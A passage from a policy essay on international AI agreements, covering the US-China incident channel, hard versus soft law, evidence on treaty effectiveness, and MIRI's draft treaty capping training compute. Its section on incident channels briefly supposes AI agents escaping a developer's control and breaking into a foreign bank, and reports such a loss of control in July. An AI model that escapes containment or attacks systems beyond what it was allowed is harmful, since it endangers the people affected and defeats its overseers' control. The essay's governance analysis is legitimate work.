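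Many countries cannot run such tests, or do much if something goes wrong. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said high-income countries have about 500 incident-response teams and low-income countries have six. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) describes the summit's formal text, the Bridgetown Call to Action, as an appeal for more investment in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, but Xinhua gives no details.

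Smaller coalitions have been quicker to address human control directly. On the day of the scientific panel's warning, Finland and Norway launched a joint call, with 22 signatories in all, for people to keep control of AI. Another example is the Paris Call for AI Security, which French President Emmanuel Macron promoted in a video message to Bridgetown. According to dpa-AFX, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it. France issued a similar call on cybersecurity in 2018. Hundreds of companies joined it, but Russia and China did not.

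Macron also argued that companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles to get access to markets. If governments wrote that condition into their own laws, a company that broke its promise could lose a great deal of money, even if the Call never became a treaty. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, wants countries to go further. In his response to the September meetings, he welcomed the calls for coordination but said that every country should now license AI developers and exclude unsafe ones from its market.

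### The United States and China, from Lima to Shenzhen

The United States and China, which have most of the world's AI computing power, have made their own arrangements. The first came in Lima on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the statement in their official accounts, so neither can deny having agreed to it. The statement is narrow, because AI could still analyze the radar data, estimate whether an attack was under way and recommend a response, as long as a person made the final choice. It also gives neither country a way to check what the other does.

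The next official texts came almost two years later. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on setting up an incident channel in his talks with Chinese officials the weekend before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) places the AI talks within consultations on economic and trade issues. Trade negotiators therefore started the channel, which helped it move quickly but may also expose it to the next dispute over tariffs or chips.

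The official summaries of the summit agree on the main points, a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for incidents, but differ on details. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which Tulsa Today reprinted as *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), says the two countries established the dialogue at the summit, with the next exchange "by November 2026". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says they agreed to establish it, with the next exchange in November. The Chinese summary also mentions a separate memorandum on crisis communication that the two militaries agreed to conclude as soon as possible.

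The White House said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". When asked about this, Beijing's foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied the agreement. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* quotes the ministry as replying that it attached importance to the American position and "respects the US side's wording". Washington may therefore announce as an agreement something that Beijing treats as an American preference.

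The leaders also described the purpose of their talks differently. Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi said at the White House that AI must always be under human control.

The same problem recurred in a more serious form after the two met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. The Chinese account is more general and does not mention military decisions. Global Times (2026), citing the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option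 to contain chip row* adds that both sides promised more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese readout, and that the United States had yet to publish its own.

Trump gave a third version. He told journalists that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails", and told Fox News that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*). He didn't say which regulations he meant.

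Xi quite possibly did accept Bessent's formula in person, since it fits with what he said in Lima. But agreeing in conversation is easier than signing a declaration, and in February 2026 both governments had declined to endorse one on military AI at a summit in A Coruña, Spain, where 35 of the 85 countries present signed. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the Shenzhen understanding would work.

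Even a written version would have to define what counts as human involvement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. An officer with ten seconds to approve a list of targets is involved in the decision but has little control over it. The other side also couldn't tell whether the officer had read the list.

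Whether the US-China AI dialogue has met depends on what counts as a meeting. Prokerala's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) interprets the "next exchange" as the leaders' own meeting in Shenzhen, in which case it took place on time. By early December, after the November date had passed, neither government appeared to have announced a session, a delegation or a result for talks in which AI specialists from both sides would work through an agenda. On 10 November Bessent described the incident channel as still being established, in remarks quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

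Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. According to a Reuters report on AsiaOne, decisions on tariff cuts and the trade truce will probably be made at that meeting. On AI, the two leaders would achieve more by agreeing on a written version of the Shenzhen understanding in English and Chinese, and by naming the offices that will answer the incident channel, than by making another general promise.

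### How an incident channel works

Suppose that AI agents running on American servers start breaking into a Chinese bank. Officials in Beijing can see the attack but cannot tell whether an American agency sent the agents, criminals rented the servers, or a company lost control of a test, as OpenAI did in July. If they believe the attack is deliberate, they have a reason to retaliate before it gets worse, whereas an accident would be a reason to wait.

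A call from Washington can help them decide whether the attack was an accident if it includes something they can check. Just saying "this was an accident" achieves little, because a government that had ordered the attack would say the same. The caller could name the company, list the network addresses the agents are using and say when engineers will shut the agents down. If the attack then stops on schedule, they have more reason to believe it was an accident.

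To update their estimate, the officials multiply their original odds of an accident by how much more likely such a call is after an accident than after a deliberate attack. If they began at even odds and consider the call four times as likely after an accident, the odds become four to one, or an 80 percent chance of an accident. A bare denial is about equally likely in both cases, so it would leave them at 50 percent.

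Washington and Moscow agreed to set up the Cold War hotline in June 1963 and first used it in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet leadership that the American aircraft heading toward the area were going to investigate. Without that message, Moscow might have thought that the United States was joining the war. The hotline left Johnson free to send the aircraft and did not oblige him to explain them.

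An AI incident channel would be just as permissive. A country could train even the most dangerous model, repeatedly lose control of it, and still comply fully by reporting each escape promptly. The channel would reduce the chance that an accident starts a conflict, but would not directly affect how often accidents happen. Regular reports might help indirectly if engineers in both countries learned from them, which is the reason Guterres gave in Bridgetown for more openness about near misses.

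A hotline also helps only if the other side answers. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane in April 2001, the US ambassador spent hours trying to get anyone in the Chinese government to take his calls. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined to speak to his American counterpart, even though the two countries already had a defense telephone link. In a crisis, Chinese leaders may want to know the facts and agree on a position before they talk, while American officials tend to see talking as the way to find out the facts.

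In an incident like the one in July, Washington could warn Beijing only after the company had discovered what its agents were doing and told the government. A useful warning would also reveal what the model can do and how its developer failed to contain it. Each government will be tempted to wait until it is sure what happened, and by then the other may have drawn its own conclusions.

Berkowitz points out that it is not clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. States settled similar questions for nuclear accidents in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, when they adopted a convention on early notification. A party must report an accident if radioactive material may cross a border and affect safety in another state, and must give the accident's time, place and nature. States agreed on the convention in months rather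 than years, probably in part because it does not limit how many reactors anyone may build. A similar convention for AI could oblige each side to give notice whenever a developer loses control of an agent that has reached computers in another country, without requiring either side to slow down.

### How the forms compare

The table compares how quickly governments or companies agreed on each arrangement, who takes part, how specific its clearest promise is, and what happens to a participant that breaks it.

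| Form | Speed | Membership | Clearest promise | If someone breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit declarations | Five months from announcement to text for Bletchley | 28 countries in 2023, more than 80 in 2026 | To work on shared risk thresholds by early 2025 | Nobody has to explain |
| Company commitments at Seoul | Signed at one summit, with nine months to publish | 20 developers | A published safety framework by a fixed date | Open letters and bad press |
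| General Assembly resolutions | Almost 17 months from promising a panel to appointing it | 193 states | The panel's size, terms and annual report | For conduct, nothing; the panel continues without the objector |
| Paris Call for AI Security | Quick to join, as each signatory decides alone | 18 leaders of countries and 11 AI leaders | Shared principles | Loss of market access, if governments adopt Macron's idea |
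| US-China incident channel | Four months after the Beijing summit | Two states | A channel for "incidents", undefined | The other side loses trust in later calls |
| Shenzhen understanding | One meeting | Two states | A human in major military operations, by the American account | The other side might never find out |

The promises that people kept, or visibly failed to keep, usually specified who would publish what, and by when. Bengio's team had to publish a report, and each of the Seoul companies had to publish a framework. The ministers at Seoul promised thresholds collectively, so no single government was responsible for writing them, and none did. A negotiator who can get only a political commitment should therefore spend less effort on strong wording and more on specifying these details.

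Small groups are faster but not always more precise. The two governments in Shenzhen put less in writing than the 193 that designed the scientific panel. Precision was easier for the panel because it restricts no one, whereas a precise rule on military decisions would restrict two armed forces and raise the question of how to check compliance.

Political commitments also depend heavily on who is in office. Between November 2023 and February 2026, the United States signed the Bletchley Declaration, refused to sign in Paris, endorsed the New Delhi text and voted against the UN panel, which it had let through without a vote six months earlier. None of this violated a legal obligation. A country thinking of giving up a large training run in return for an American or Chinese promise would need to judge how much of that promise would survive a change of leader or mood.

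## Deciding whether the agreement should be legally binding

A government that gives up a large training run in return for a promise wants the promise to outlast the leader who made it. Governments usually try to ensure this by making the promise legally binding, but that slows the negotiation, gives more people a chance to block the result, and tempts the parties to promise less.

### What legal force adds

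A state that breaks a treaty gives all its other treaty partners a reason to doubt it. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal argue in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000) that this makes legal commitments more credible, because a government cannot easily pass off a violation as a special case. A government accused of breaking a treaty also has to justify itself under the treaty's text or the general rules on treaties. It cannot simply say that circumstances have changed, as it could with a political commitment.

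The effects at home may matter more for AI. The domestic laws that apply a training cap to companies stay in force under the next government unless someone repeals them. A treaty can also help a regulator defend its rules against legal challenges from companies. When the tobacco company Philip Morris challenged Uruguay's cigarette packaging rules before an international tribunal, Uruguay relied on the World Health Organization's tobacco convention and won in 2016. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* describes the convention as being of paramount importance to that defense. A country that shut foreign AI developers out of its market for failing a safety test might face similar claims.

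Legal force doesn't guarantee that a powerful state will obey. China and the United States, the two states that matter most for frontier AI, have each ignored an international ruling when they thought the stakes were high enough. In 2016 a tribunal in The Hague ruled for the Philippines against China's claims in the South China Sea. Browne (2026) recalls in *China's maritime playbook for AI* that China's foreign ministry called the ruling "nothing but a scrap of paper" and that pressure on Philippine boats increased. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that US support for rebels in Nicaragua was unlawful. The United States rejected the judgment and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance.

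### Obligation, precision and delegation

International lawyers call a precise, binding agreement with an outside body to apply it *hard law*, and weaker arrangements *soft law*. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott and Keohane, 2000) breaks this contrast into three properties that can vary separately. Obligation means the rules legally bind states. Precision means the rules clearly define what states must do. Delegation means the parties have authorized a third party, such as a court or an inspectorate, to interpret or apply the rules. Abbott and Snidal use the same three properties and treat each as a matter of degree.

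Some existing arrangements would score roughly as follows.

| Arrangement | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | High | High | High; an international agency sends inspectors |
| Council of Europe AI convention | High for states that ratify | Low | Low |
| Iran nuclear deal (2015) | Low | High | High; UN nuclear inspectors check |
| UN norms for states in cyberspace (2015) | None | Moderate | None |
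| US-China AI incident channel | None apparent | Low | None |

The Iran nuclear deal shows that an agreement can have strict limits and inspectors without being a treaty. Iran promised to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of it, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency checked that it did. The Obama administration told Congress that the deal consisted of political commitments. Trump withdrew in May 2018, while the inspectors were still reporting that Iran was within the limits. Withdrawing did not break a treaty, though critics said it defied the Security Council resolution that had endorsed the deal. Iran began exceeding the limits about a year later.

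An AI agreement could copy this design, with a numerical cap on training and inspectors to check compliance, but no ratification. Countries could probably agree on it faster than on a treaty, but its survival, like the original's, would depend heavily on the next election.

### Why governments choose soft law

Abbott and Snidal give several reasons for choosing soft law. Negotiating a precise and binding text takes a lot of work, since every word might be used against a state later. Delegating authority means giving up some sovereignty, which states guard most closely in matters of national security. If nobody knows how a technology will develop, a binding rule may turn out to be wrong, and a soft one lets states learn before they commit. Soft law also allows compromise between states that want a strong agreement now and states that aren't ready for one.

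Charles Lipson's *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (1991) puts more weight on speed and secrecy. Governments choose informal agreements to avoid a visible pledge or ratification, to keep the terms easy to change, or to settle something quickly. In one of his cases, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, John F. Kennedy privately assured the Soviet leadership that American missiles would leave Turkey, a promise he could hardly have put before the Senate. The secrecy made the deal possible, but it also meant only a handful of people knew what the United States had promised.

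Guzman and Meyer (2010) argue in *International Soft Law* that when a state breaks a treaty, it loses reputation and no other state gains from that loss. If the parties expect some violations even under a binding agreement, perhaps because the rule is unclear or because accidents happen, making the agreement binding increases the overall harm from those violations. A binding form is therefore worthwhile only if it deters enough violations to outweigh that added harm. A duty to report AI incidents within hours might be a poor candidate for legal force, because honest governments will sometimes miss the deadline.

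Soft law can also be slow. According to the Indian Express, a UN expert group on cybersecurity first met in 2004 and took until 2015 to produce 11 voluntary norms, such as not attacking critical infrastructure. The next round of talks deadlocked over self-defense and the laws of war. Governments argued over these norms for a decade, even though they weren't binding, because they expected the wording to matter later. States can also use a soft text to weaken a binding one they dislike, as *Hard Vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) discusses.

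Governments have nevertheless increasingly turned to non-binding agreements. In *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (2023), the law professors Curtis Bradley, Jack Goldsmith and Oona Hathaway built two databases of more than 3,000 such agreements made by the United States. They found that many of the country's most consequential recent agreements were wholly or largely non-binding, and that for decades no government office had kept a full record of them.

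Since 2023, Congress has required the State Department to report the more important non-binding agreements, but those made by the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt. An AI understanding between the two militaries could therefore go unreported, and an oral understanding like the one in Shenzhen probably doesn't have to be reported either. This secrecy makes agreements easier to reach, but it also makes it harder for a later government to know what its predecessor promised.

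### The trade between form and substance

Kal Raustiala's *Form and Substance in International Agreements* (2005) argues that an agreement is either a contract, which is legally binding, or a pledge, which is not, with no degrees of hardness in between. Agreements do vary by degree in their substance, meaning how much they ask states to change, and their structure, meaning how closely anyone checks. Governments trade form, substance and structure against each other. A government that is nervous about breaking the law may accept a binding agreement only if the target is easy or the checking is weak, but it might sign an ambitious pledge because failure would be embarrassing rather than illegal.

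In 1987, for example, ministers from the countries around the North Sea made a non-binding declaration that they would roughly halve the flow of several pollutants into the sea by 1995. Most countries met the target for phosphorus, but most missed it for nitrogen, which comes largely from farms and is harder to control. If the target had been binding, governments that expected trouble with their farmers would probably have insisted on a lower one, and phosphorus pollution might have fallen less.

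This means that a negotiator may have to accept weaker limits to get a binding agreement. Suppose Beijing would pledge to stay below a certain amount of training compute but would sign a treaty only at ten times that amount. The treaty is then better only if it reduces the risk of cheating or withdrawal enough to justify the weaker limit. It may well not, particularly if neither side plans to use that much compute for several years.

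### Why good compliance can mean little

States obey most treaties most of the time. Abram and Antonia Chayes, in *The New Sovereignty* (1995), concluded from this that punishment is rarely necessary. They argued that violations usually come from unclear texts or from governments that lack the money and staff to comply, so the remedy is clearer rules and practical help.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that states may comply with their treaties because the treaties require so little. They define the depth of an agreement as how far it moves states from what they would have done without it, so states can comply perfectly with a treaty that has no depth.

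It would be easy to write an AI treaty that every party complies with but that has no effect. For example, the treaty could ban training runs above 10³⁰ FLOP. A million chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, would need about 79 years to reach that total, so every party would comply for years without any developer changing its plans.

Deeper agreements are harder to hold together because they forbid things that states want to do. A simple version of the reasoning comes from the theory of repeated games. If a state cheats, it gains something at once, and from the next year on it loses the benefits of cooperation because the others stop restraining themselves. The state complies as long as:

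gain from cheating ≤ yearly loss afterwards × δ / (1 − δ)

Here δ (delta) is the weight the state gives to next year compared with this year. If δ is 0.9, the fraction equals 9, so a yearly loss of 2 is enough to deter a state that would gain up to 18 by cheating. A deeper agreement needs a heavier penalty. If a stricter limit raises the gain from cheating to 50, for example, the yearly loss has to be at least about 5.6.

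An AI cap might fail this test because the formula assumes that a cheater will suffer the loss in later years. A government would expect no effective punishment if it believed that a secret training run would give it a decisive and permanent advantage. Other governments would therefore have to discover the run and respond before it finished.

Trade law fits the argument fairly well. Under the original trade agreement of 1947, a government that lost a dispute could block the ruling against it. When states accepted much deeper commitments and created the World Trade Organization in 1995, they removed that veto.

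AI diplomacy has produced at least one agreement that has legal form but requires very little of its members. On 16 July 2026, 29 states signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. According to Daily Sabah's *WAICO confronts Pax Silica*, the organization has no budget mechanism, sets no binding standards for its members, and is open to any sovereign state. It mostly offers training for officials in poorer countries, and may prove useful for that. But its members' compliance will not show whether they would accept a limit on AI.

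A shallow agreement can still be a reasonable start if it creates a body that later takes on harder work. Comparing the agreement's limit with what each party intended to build without it shows how shallow it is. Chip orders and planned data centers partly reveal those intentions.

### Whether treaties change behavior

The largest attempt to measure the effects of treaties concluded, in the words of its title, that "international treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects" (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022). The researchers screened 24,096 records and found 224 studies that had measured a treaty's effects statistically. They could combine the results of 82 of these, which gave 199 estimates for 53 treaties.

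The team found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security had no significant effect in the intended direction. Some results were the opposite of what was intended. Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labor, while the main trade agreement was associated with less. They suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic reward, knowing they will face few consequences for ignoring them.

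The team also found that enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty's institutions, was the only design choice associated with better results outside trade and finance. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. In Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, Mathieu Poirier, one of the team, adds that treaties negotiated by a small group, perhaps fewer than five countries, seemed to do better than those with hundreds of parties. Researchers also measured larger effects soon after signing than after ratification. This may mean that the attention and pressure around a negotiation change behavior more than the legal duty does. If so, a political commitment negotiated just as publicly could provide much of the same benefit.

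These findings are a fair argument against a UN treaty on AI that has no penalties. They are much weaker evidence about a cap agreed between the United States and China, because the review covered only treaties with more than two parties and so left out the American-Soviet arms treaties, the closest precedents. They are also weaker because, as Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge, the treaties without measurable effects include some that researchers have not studied well enough.

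The method may also understate the effects of treaties with few members. To compare outcomes as different as child labor and trade flows, the team converted the results into Z-statistics. A Z-statistic is normally the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty. If a treaty cut weapons by 30 percent with a standard error of 20 points, its Z-statistic would be 1.5, below the usual threshold for statistical significance of about 2. With a standard error of 5 points, the same cut would score 6. Researchers have little data on a treaty that restrains only five nuclear powers, so even a large effect can be hard to tell from chance.

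The apparent effect of enforcement may be due to which states joined, since states that already intend to comply have less to fear from sanctions and may be more willing to accept them. The definition of enforcement also seems to have narrowed. The review's published plan, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, gives "naming and shaming" as an example, whereas Poirier describes enforcement as a specific consequence that a court, committee or other legal authority can impose. However, the plan already included comparisons by policy field and by enforcement, so the team did not choose them after seeing the data.

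Arms control resembles trade in that every party cares whether the others comply. A country lowers its tariffs in exchange for lower tariffs elsewhere, and it can raise them again if the other side cheats. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* contrasts trade with human rights, where one government gains little when another treats its own citizens well. The parties' interest in each other's compliance is why independent inspection is so important in disarmament, and a cap on AI would create the same interest. But a trade partner can retaliate with a tariff of roughly the right size, while a state that answers a forbidden training run with one of its own doubles the danger.

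Contrary to the general result, *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (Fuhrmann and Lupu, 2016) found that members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, even after trying to correct for the fact that states with no interest in these weapons were the most likely to join. No statistical correction can fully account for what a government wanted before it signed, but the study is better evidence about an AI cap than an average across treaties on fishing and children's rights.

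### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives

The best case for a non-binding limit comes from the last months of the Soviet Union. After a failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, American officials worried about who would control thousands of Soviet tactical nuclear weapons if the country broke up. These were smaller weapons meant for the battlefield or for use at sea, and no treaty limited them. The United States and the Soviet Union had just signed START I, a treaty on long-range weapons, after nine years of negotiation, and it took over three more years to enter into force.

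President George H. W. Bush chose not to negotiate. A small group of officials prepared a plan in about three weeks, and on 27 September 1991 he announced that the United States would destroy all its nuclear artillery shells and its warheads for short-range ground-launched missiles, roughly 2,000 weapons. It would also take tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same. Mikhail Gorbachev answered eight days later with similar promises, and in January 1992 Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended them for Russia.

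The withdrawals went quickly. By May 1992 the tactical weapons in the other former Soviet republics had gone to Russia, and in early July Bush announced that the American withdrawals were complete. Destroying the weapons took longer, and the United States did not dismantle its last nuclear artillery shell until 2003. These pledges, known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, probably removed more warheads from service than any arms treaty has.

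Neither side could check the other's cuts, because there were no inspections and no exchange of data. Western estimates of the Soviet tactical arsenal in 1991 ranged from about 12,000 warheads to nearly 22,000. The gap between the lowest and highest estimates was several times larger than the number of ground-launched weapons Bush had promised to destroy. American estimates of Russia's current stock are between 1,000 and 2,000, so most of the old weapons are evidently gone, but nobody outside Russia knows exactly how many or when.

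The initiatives also had no procedure for resolving disputes. In 2004 a senior American official said that Russia had not entirely fulfilled its commitments. The Russian government replied that it had made a goodwill gesture and had no obligations to fulfill, which was legally correct. In 2023 Russia announced that it was moving tactical nuclear weapons to Belarus, three decades after removing them from there. The same year Congress ordered a new nuclear cruise missile for submarines, a kind of weapon that Bush had withdrawn from them. Neither government had to notify the other or explain its decision.

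By the standard of Downs and his co-authors, the initiatives may have been shallower than their size would lead one to think. Bush was giving up weapons that his armed forces wanted less each year. With Germany reunited and the Warsaw Pact gone, short-range shells in Germany no longer had obvious targets, and the US Navy was largely glad to be rid of weapons that took up space and needed special guards. The Soviet side had its own reasons to gather its warheads in one place.

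The United States could attempt a similar exchange on AI by announcing that no American company would start a training run above a certain size for six months, and inviting China to match it. But Bush commanded the weapons he gave up, whereas frontier models belong to companies, and a president would probably need a new law or emergency powers to make those companies stop training. The models are also among the most valuable things the companies make. A pause would be easier to reverse, because a developer can restart a training run in a day, while shells take far longer to bring back once they have been shipped across an ocean or sent to a dismantling plant.

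### Choosing a form for AI

The urgent legal work that Koh and Walton call for can begin without a treaty. In a 2012 lecture, Harold Koh, a former chief lawyer of the State Department, described "nonlegal understandings" between governments as an ordinary part of modern international lawmaking, alongside treaties and custom.

Another article in Just Security argues that governments should not overlook the laws, non-binding norms and accountability mechanisms they already have. The International Court of Justice stated in 1949, for example, that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used to harm the rights of other states. If a government knew that a company's AI agents were attacking foreign hospitals and did nothing, it would probably be breaching this rule today. But the rule does not limit what the company may train, and a government that learns of the attack only afterward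 can say it did not know. The article also mentions a call by more than 300 experts and 90 organizations for an international agreement on AI red lines by the end of 2026, a deadline governments are about to miss.

The Indian Express proposes combining several forms: binding national law where the leading developers operate, agreed thresholds that trigger testing, mandatory reporting of incidents across borders, a scientific body, and inspections modeled on the IAEA's for only the most capable systems. This seems more practical than choosing one form for everything, because the case for legal force differs from task to task.

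A non-binding agreement is the better choice when each side would be willing to act if it knew the other would too, and when being cheated would do little harm. It also suits matters that change every few months. Shared methods for testing models and the incident channel both fit this description. A government that uses a poor test or reports an incident late harms the other side somewhat, but it doesn't gain a decisive lead. Negotiating a treaty on either would mainly cause delay.

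Legal force is worth its drawbacks when each party must give up something valuable for years and rely on the other to keep doing the same. It also helps when inspectors need a right to enter private buildings, even though they might expose secrets, and when governments must compel companies to comply. A strict cap on frontier training meets all of these conditions. Browne sees no prospect that the United States and China will agree to anything like this, because China would view it as containment. If he is right, the two countries might still agree to a treaty with a cap too high to matter. In that case, a political commitment to a lower cap, with some way to check compliance, would reduce the danger more.

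A binding agreement can still allow its technical details to be updated. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a simplified procedure for changing technical parts of its annexes, in which a recommended change takes effect if no party objects within 90 days. An AI treaty could use a similar procedure to update its definition of a training run. A treaty can also leave some commitments non-binding. The Paris Agreement legally obliges countries to set targets for their emissions and report on them, but not to meet the targets.

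Pledges can also prepare for a treaty. Baker notes that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1990 to reduce their chemical weapons and to work toward a global ban, which followed in 1993. The 1990 agreement was meant to be binding but never entered into force, so its contribution was political. He also notes that negotiating the IAEA statute took more than ten years, counting from the first UN discussions. Two governments that expected AI talks to take even a quarter of that time would need an interim arrangement. Each could pledge to stay below a cap for twelve months while the talks continued. If the pledge stated its end date, neither would risk more than a year of restraint if the talks failed.

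## Deciding what to limit

A pledge to stay below a cap for twelve months must define what the cap measures. The parties could limit the computation used in a training run or the number of chips a country owns. They could instead forbid particular abilities, such as designing a virus, or particular uses. Most draft treaties limit training compute, and many of their difficulties follow from that choice.

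### Turning a ban on superintelligence into a number

The best-known proposal is to ban the development of superintelligence, with no mention of compute. The Future of Life Institute published it as a short statement in October 2025, and tens of thousands of people signed. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be developed safely and the public strongly supports it. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, the campaigner Miotti (2026) urged governments to impose a ban now and not wait for another warning.

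A ban on superintelligence would be hard to enforce, because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which an inspector can't safely test for. Under the proposed agreement, the parties would therefore assume that anyone who trains a model above its limits without permission was aiming for superintelligence. Inspectors would then only have to establish how large the training run was.

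### The MIRI agreement, article by article

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley whose leaders expect superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone. Their draft has 15 articles. In Article I, each party promises not to develop superintelligence or permit work that materially advances toward it. Article II contains the definitions.

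Article III sets up the supervising body. An Executive Council, which at first consists of only the United States and China, sets policy by consensus. Below it, a technical body under a Director-General runs the system from day to day, and either country can veto its decisions. Another version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, has the same compute limits but a very different council. It appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The council in this draft has 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and decides most questions by majority. The United States and China could both be outvoted, which makes the draft fairer to other countries but much harder for the two most important countries to accept.

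Article IV limits training. Post-training here means further training of a finished model, or any training of a model that existed before the agreement.

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, nobody may carry out a training run.
- Above 10²³ FLOP, nobody may carry out a post-training run.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must submit its code and data, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
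- Below 10²² FLOP, developers need no permission.

The cap is below the training compute the industry already uses. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Developers could keep running these models but not improve them much, so the agreement would hold AI at roughly its current level. The technical body could also permit larger runs for purposes it considers safe, such as medicine or self-driving cars. Companies would presumably try hard to qualify for those exceptions.

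Article V requires any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 in total in 2025) to be in a declared facility within 120 days. The owners keep their chips and can still use them remotely. The figure of 16 comes from the training limits. Running at half their top speed in a low-precision format, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, the reporting threshold, and two years to reach 10²⁴, the threshold for the ban. A hidden cluster of that size could therefore easily exceed the reporting threshold but would take a long time to break the ban.

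Article VI covers chip production. Factories that inspectors can't monitor have to stop making AI chips. Members may normally sell chips to one another, but both governments on the council have to approve any sale of chip-making machines, since a country could stock up on machines and then leave the agreement. Non-members would normally get neither chips nor machines. Article VII lets inspectors check what the declared chips are doing.

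Articles VIII and IX, the most unusual part of the draft, restrict research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread training over many small sites, advances in making AI chips, and better chip designs. The technical body decides which topics governments must only monitor and which they must stop people from funding, publishing or teaching. Each country sets up an agency to penalize violations, and American and Chinese officials may interview researchers. The draft estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff in total, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them.

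These articles face two serious objections. The factories that make AI chips use some of the same processes for phone chips, so a ban on improving those processes would probably hold back ordinary electronics too. The hope behind the draft, that damage outside AI would be negligible, seems optimistic. Safety research is also hard to separate from research that makes AI more capable. Training models on human ratings of their answers began partly as safety research and then helped make ChatGPT a success. The halt is meant to give safety researchers time, but a strict reading of Article VIII could stop some of their work.

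The remaining articles cover surprise inspections (X), disputes (XI), sanctions and, as a last resort, force (XII), tests of permitted models (XIII), amendments (XIV), and withdrawal on a year's notice (XV). The paper acknowledges that the political will for all this doesn't exist yet, and suggests building up to it in stages.

### How the other drafts differ

Miotti drafted a treaty with Akash Wasil three years before his article. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) uses the same 10²⁴ FLOP cap but starts regulating at 10²¹ FLOP. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) review the early proposals, including the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC), and propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty.

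The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040* describes a "Plan A" in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarize it as a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions, in which AI systems build better AI systems ever faster. According to *A short summary of AI 2040*, countries first declare their computing power and pause all new training, then negotiate what comes next.

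| Draft | Thresholds | What happens above them | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP; 10²³ for post-training | Inspectors' approval above 10²²; a ban above 10²⁴, and above 10²³ for post-training | The United States and China, by consensus |
| Miotti | 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP | Safety regulation above 10²¹; a ban above 10²⁴ | A yearly conference of the parties, later an international agency |
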